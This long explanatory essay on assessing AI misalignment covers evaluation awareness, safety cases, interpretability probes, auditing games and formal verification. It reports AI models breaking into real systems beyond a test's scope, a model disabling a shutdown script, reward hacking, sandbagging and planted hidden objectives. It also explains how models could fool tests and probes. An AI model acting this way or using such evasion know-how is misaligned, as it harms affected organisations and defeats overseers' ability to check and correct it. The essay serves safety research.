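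The accidental kind of condition is surely common, because no set of tests covers everything that users do. There is less evidence about models that behave well in tests because they are tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects precedents from other fields. In the best known, Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to lower their emissions during official tests. In another, researchers evolving simulated organisms tried to prevent fast replication by checking replication rates in certain episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. This happened without planning or deceit, because selection removed only the fast replicators that the checks could detect. Training also selects on what developers measure, so it could have a similar effect on AI models, though nobody knows how strong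 the effect is.

A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of alignment if the model can recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If it is, it puts a security flaw into 1% of its work, at random. A clean record on 1,000 tests would reduce the probability of misalignment from one half to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test and had a reason to pass, it would pass every time, and the same record would leave the probability at one half.

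### How well models recognise tests

How close real models are to the second case depends partly on how well they can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests.

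Models have since become more likely to tell tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which miclchen cites in the informal field review *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the share of transcripts in which it mentions a test is only a minimum for how often it recognises one. But a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. In one example from Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered giving wrong answers on a biology test, wrote that this might be a test of its ethics, and then answered correctly. The transcript doesn't show what it would have done if it had thought the situation was real.

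A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. This can be just as dangerous, because many tests require actions that would be harmful outside a test.

### What the incidents of 2026 added

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the models internet access.

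In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate can't be applied to ordinary customers' use, because the test called for hacking and the institute ran the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

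A model's score on a simulated break-in doesn't show whether it would stop if the target were real. The incidents provided evidence on this only because their targets were real. They also showed that a serious failure can go unnoticed in test records for months. Anthropic found three of its four cases in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, which dated from January, in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

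Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring, but its reliability depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

People disagreed about what the incidents showed. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A break-in alone does not show why the model did it. The model might have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, or it might have suspected the target was real and carried on. This is an example of the identifiability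 problem, though investigators can make some progress on it if they have the model's written reasoning.

### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

A developer can try to avoid the question of a model's aims by arguing that the model couldn't do serious harm whatever its aims were. Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini had neither, though lacking one would be enough for the argument.

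*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review, taking about four person-months, of DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacked the abilities needed for scheming. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only "weak confirmation" for the more important claim, that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need to do harm in use. These are judgments, not measurements, but the second claim is harder to support because in use a model may have tools, stored memories and accumulated context that it didn't have in the tests. DeepMind also had no proof that Gemini was not sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. An argument that a model lacks certain abilities therefore still depends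 partly on the model's aims, since a model could do badly on the tests on purpose.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. In both cases, a single change to a powerful system got past ordinary checks, though nobody was hiding anything.

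The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas a model that sabotaged a system on purpose would have to make its change look harmless to whoever checked it. That takes some stealth, but perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

Several other objections concern what the safety case left out. DeepMind did not define severe harm. It said that the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not say what evidence would make the case no longer valid, although developers are trying to give models some of the abilities that DeepMind said they lacked. One of these is awareness of their own situation, which makes models more useful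 as assistants.

DeepMind may have intended the case only as research, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had affected the decision to release Gemini. They praised the company for publishing the argument and its tests, without which they could not have found these problems. They also concluded that black-box tests alone can't give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. Bloomfield had already reached that view in earlier work with John Rushby, so it is not an independent finding of the review.

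### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from misaligned models. If these claims are independent, a mistake in one need not invalidate the whole argument.

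Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

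METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than its reasoning. If the models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, the conclusion holds only for those models.

### Why the argument from limited capability weakens

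*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) gave a similar verdict on an earlier generation of models, putting the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Testers have to repeat an assessment based on limited capability for each new model, and this gets harder as models improve, because the assessment requires tasks that the model can't do.

In 2026, evaluators were already running short of tasks hard enough to find the limits of models' abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably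 by itself, but it based this judgement partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

By November the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. METR had much more access for this review, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This suggests that limited capability will support a verdict of low risk for only a few more generations of models. It does not suggest that a disaster was close, because such thresholds are meant to be crossed well before one.

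Greater capability also reduces what developers can learn from the tests that remain. A model that understands its situation better can recognise more tests, and a model that plans better can do more with that knowledge. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model would always pass their tests. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 1%. If a more capable dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. The test results could look the same in both cases, so assessors would need other evidence to tell which case they were in.

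## What partial knowledge of the inside and checks on outputs can add

Nobody can fully explain a large model, and a clean test record means less once the model can recognise tests. Developers still have evidence besides the model's behaviour. They can look inside it for one thing at a time, such as whether it has classified the current conversation as a test, without understanding the rest. In some fields people can check each answer, so they don't need to trust the model that produced it. Developers also know a good deal about how they trained the model.

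### Reading one property with a probe

A linear probe is a short formula that turns a model's activations for one token into a single score. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations at one layer, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the probe's weights, and *b* is its constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score *s* into a probability. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 3. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 1 and a constant of −2, the score would be 1 and the probability 73%.

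Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. To build a probe for lying, they might collect a thousand true answers from a model and a thousand lies they told it to give. They would record the activations for each answer, calculate the weights that best separate the two groups, and test the probe on new examples. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with tens of billions for a large model, so a developer can run it on every answer. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect in real time when a model is getting a good score by cheating instead of doing its task. However, a probe that works on familiar kinds of cheating may miss a new one.

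A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tried to extract properties such as sentence length and grammatical categories from activations, and they warn researchers to be careful about what the presence of information proves. For example, the activations might encode the length of a sentence without that affecting the model's answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the property inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

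One way to do this is with a steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations as it runs. The simplest kind is the difference between the model's activations on two sorts of prompt. Anthropic used one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference, the rate rose to about 8%.

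This was still a behavioural test, but it was informative again because the researchers had found and altered one property inside the model. The 8% isn't the rate in ordinary use. The vector only partly solved the problem, and altering activations can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

### When simpler methods win

Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone has chosen to look for, a sparse autoencoder can reveal features that nobody expected. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expected a probe built from a few of an autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but that probes and steering vectors work better when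 researchers already know which concept they want. One likely reason is that an autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations and loses some information in doing so, whereas a probe can use all of that information to detect a single concept.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. It did this even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like a wish to survive. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, it always complied.

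### Searching for planted secrets

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. We can't tell from this experiment how much the weights helped, though it is often cited in favour of internal access. Every team that had the weights also had the data, and only one team had neither.

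Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

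| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools are behavioural, and they worked this well only when another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they were no better than chat.

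Internal tools helped with some models. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour using documents that described it and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Honesty steering hurt the agent's results partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output of programming problems. The model had learned to cheat on such problems, so this was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

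The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable agent might have followed up that clue. The agent could also elicit the planted behaviours in conversation if it found the right prompt. A model that behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test would be much harder to catch this way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

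In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for examining a model's internals help when the model's own explanations are useless. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

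When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each fact. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help, apparently because they mostly showed which facts the model had read rather than which ones it used to decide.

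Those results may partly reflect how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of them and found that training had damaged their general abilities. Their conversation scores, for example, were 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a middle layer's activations would predict, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and they report it for one tool out of nine. But a tool that fails on damaged models might do better on the undamaged ones that people use.

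Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for internal tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in ordinary words, and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is evidence that looking inside a model is useful in itself, whereas Marks's experiment couldn't separate that benefit from the benefit of having the data. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model took a situation to be a test but didn't write this in its output.

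Training rewards these descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can report thoughts that never occurred, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

### Why two laboratories narrowed their aims

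Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it couldn't tell whether it was making progress. Its researchers had spent months getting sparse autoencoders to reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but didn't know what the added accuracy would make possible. They learned much more once they tried to use the autoencoders for something. The field's useful results had also come from very incomplete understanding, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case. And models had become capable enough to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests.

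The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it. The researchers have to keep checking whether the task still matches the problem, because a lie detector could score perfectly on models that openly think "I should lie now" and still miss one that lies strategically. They accept that complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop working on it.

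A reader of the announcement objected that nobody could have predicted the use of Newton's mechanics, and that research judged by short-term results may never produce a breakthrough. The team replied that this might be true, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. Cammarata's essay appeared ten months later. If he is right that most neurons in large models are already understandable, the laboratory may have given up its larger aim shortly before better tools arrived.

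Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities too. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Incidents such as the unauthorised break-ins had created a demand for investigators to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does basic research, but more of it concerns broad patterns in a model's thinking. For example, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

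Lindsey also expects that people will learn less from models' written reasoning, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning is most reliable when a model needs it to do a task.

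Both teams changed their aims when deciding how to spend limited time while models improved quickly, so neither change is evidence that part of a model's competence can't be explained. The changes do show that people with some of the best tools and access don't expect a full explanation soon enough to rely on it.

### What a clean reading shows about absence

A linear probe's failure to find a property, such as deception, doesn't show that the model's activations lack it. Suppose that two activations are each either 1 or −1, and that the model is lying when they match. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the matching pairs from the others, so if all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe is right three-quarters of the time. A probe that multiplied the two activations together would be right every time.

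Researchers may also have trained the probe on the wrong examples. If they used lies that they had told a model to tell, the probe may detect obedience to that instruction and miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. A probe also measures only the model's current activations, and a model that will start to deceive people only when it gets a certain opportunity may have no such plan in its activations during a test.

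Training a model against a probe can make the probe's clean readings worthless. *The Story So Far* considers a developer who finds the direction for a concept such as dishonesty and punishes the model for using it, while still rewarding the model for tasks that the concept helps with. Training could then lead the model to represent the same concept in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The probe would show no dishonesty, even though the model was no more honest than before.

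Proving that a property never affects a model's answers requires accounting for every route from the input to the output, which comes close to a full explanation. This can be possible for a small circuit with few connections. In the 2025 interview *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding large models well enough to give robust guarantees. The podcaster Robert Wiblin summarised a more modest hope from the same interview, that tools might detect 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. That would still miss about 19% of them, so the hope depends on combining such tools with other methods.

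If a probe doesn't detect a property such as deception, that is therefore evidence of its absence only to the extent that the probe would have detected it if it were present. Researchers can estimate this by planting the property in copies of the model and counting how often the probe finds it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely planted deception resembles deception that arises on its own, which nobody knows.

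### Checking the answer instead of the model

People can check some answers without knowing how anyone found them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do.

Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics, makes the same kind of check possible for proofs. Its core is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a model that guessed, or a model that was trying to mislead people. A false theorem will not pass unless the checking program has a fault.

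In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and Lean verified some of the proofs. Nobody can explain in any detail how the models came up with the ideas, which makes the skill as opaque as any that Cheng had in mind. The verified results are still about as certain as anything people know.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a theorem about fractions may cover cases that a mathematician would call meaningless. But experts can read the statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof. People also can't tell from a correct proof what else the model did while working on it, such as whether it broke into another organisation's computer to look for the answer.

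The method works for some software too. A programmer can specify what a program must do and then prove that it does this for every possible input, which no amount of testing could establish. Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making such verification feasible at a much larger scale.

The hard part is then describing what counts as a correct output. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could write a similar pair for good medical advice.

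### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three components:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of excluding it.

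For a robot arm that works near people, the world model would describe how fast the arm and the people can move. The specification might forbid the arm to move faster than 10 centimetres a second within half a metre of anyone. Before each movement, the verifier would search for a proof that the planned path obeys this rule, and the motors would run only if it found one. The AI system that plans the movements could be completely opaque.

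Someone has to be able to write down what counts as safe. That is possible for distances, speeds and doses, but much harder for a chatbot that advises people about their health or politics, because nobody has a formula for what counts as misleading someone. A list of forbidden acts is not enough, since a system that searches hard for the best plan is likely to find harmful acts the list left out. If the specification is very strict, a useless system can satisfy it, just as a robot arm that never moves would satisfy the rule above.

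The world model can also be wrong. If a child runs towards the arm faster than the model allows for, the child may get hurt even though the proof is valid. For a robot in a cage, engineers can justify generous assumptions about what might happen. To prove that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody, they would need a reliable model of much of biology. An AI system might help to write one, but people would have to decide whether to trust a description too large to check, which is the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

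Checking outputs one at a time can fail even when every check is correct. Someone who wants to build a weapon could ask for instructions in fifty harmless-looking pieces. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover the whole sequence, including any pieces the person got from other models.

Despite these limits, in many uses a simple check protects people better than any study of the model. The shop with the refund chatbot could program its payment system to reject any refund above $10. It would then know, without testing the chatbot, that no single refund could cost it more than $10.

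### What the training record adds

Developers know which data they used, what they rewarded and what they changed during training. Lillicrap and Kording would accept this kind of recipe as an explanation. It does little to predict particular answers, but it can rule out some behaviors. For example, a model can't single out one random 1,000-bit password unless something in its history led it to do so. Tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by such a password, but investigators who suspected one could search for its source if they had a complete and secure record of the training data and code.

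The record is less help against an aim that nobody deliberately gave the model. The clock-arithmetic network was trained only on sums, yet it learned trigonometry that appears nowhere in its data. A hidden objective could arise in the same way, as a by-product of what training rewarded. Developers can at least look for rewards that would encourage one, such as a scoring system that a model can cheat.

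Earlier versions of a model are also useful. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent access to a model's activations from before and after further training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. But Minder's models had trained on narrow topics, which leaves unusually clear traces, and the months of varied training that produce a commercial model may not leave traces as clear.

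The training record also helps assessors decide how much to trust their other evidence. If developers rewarded a model for clean probe readings, or for written reasoning that looked harmless, assessors should give those signs much less weight. The training method can matter just as much. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent found the planted behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained.

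Outsiders seldom see any of this, and METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes and company records, and to interview staff. They also want each audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, which for an AI system can happen within days. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.
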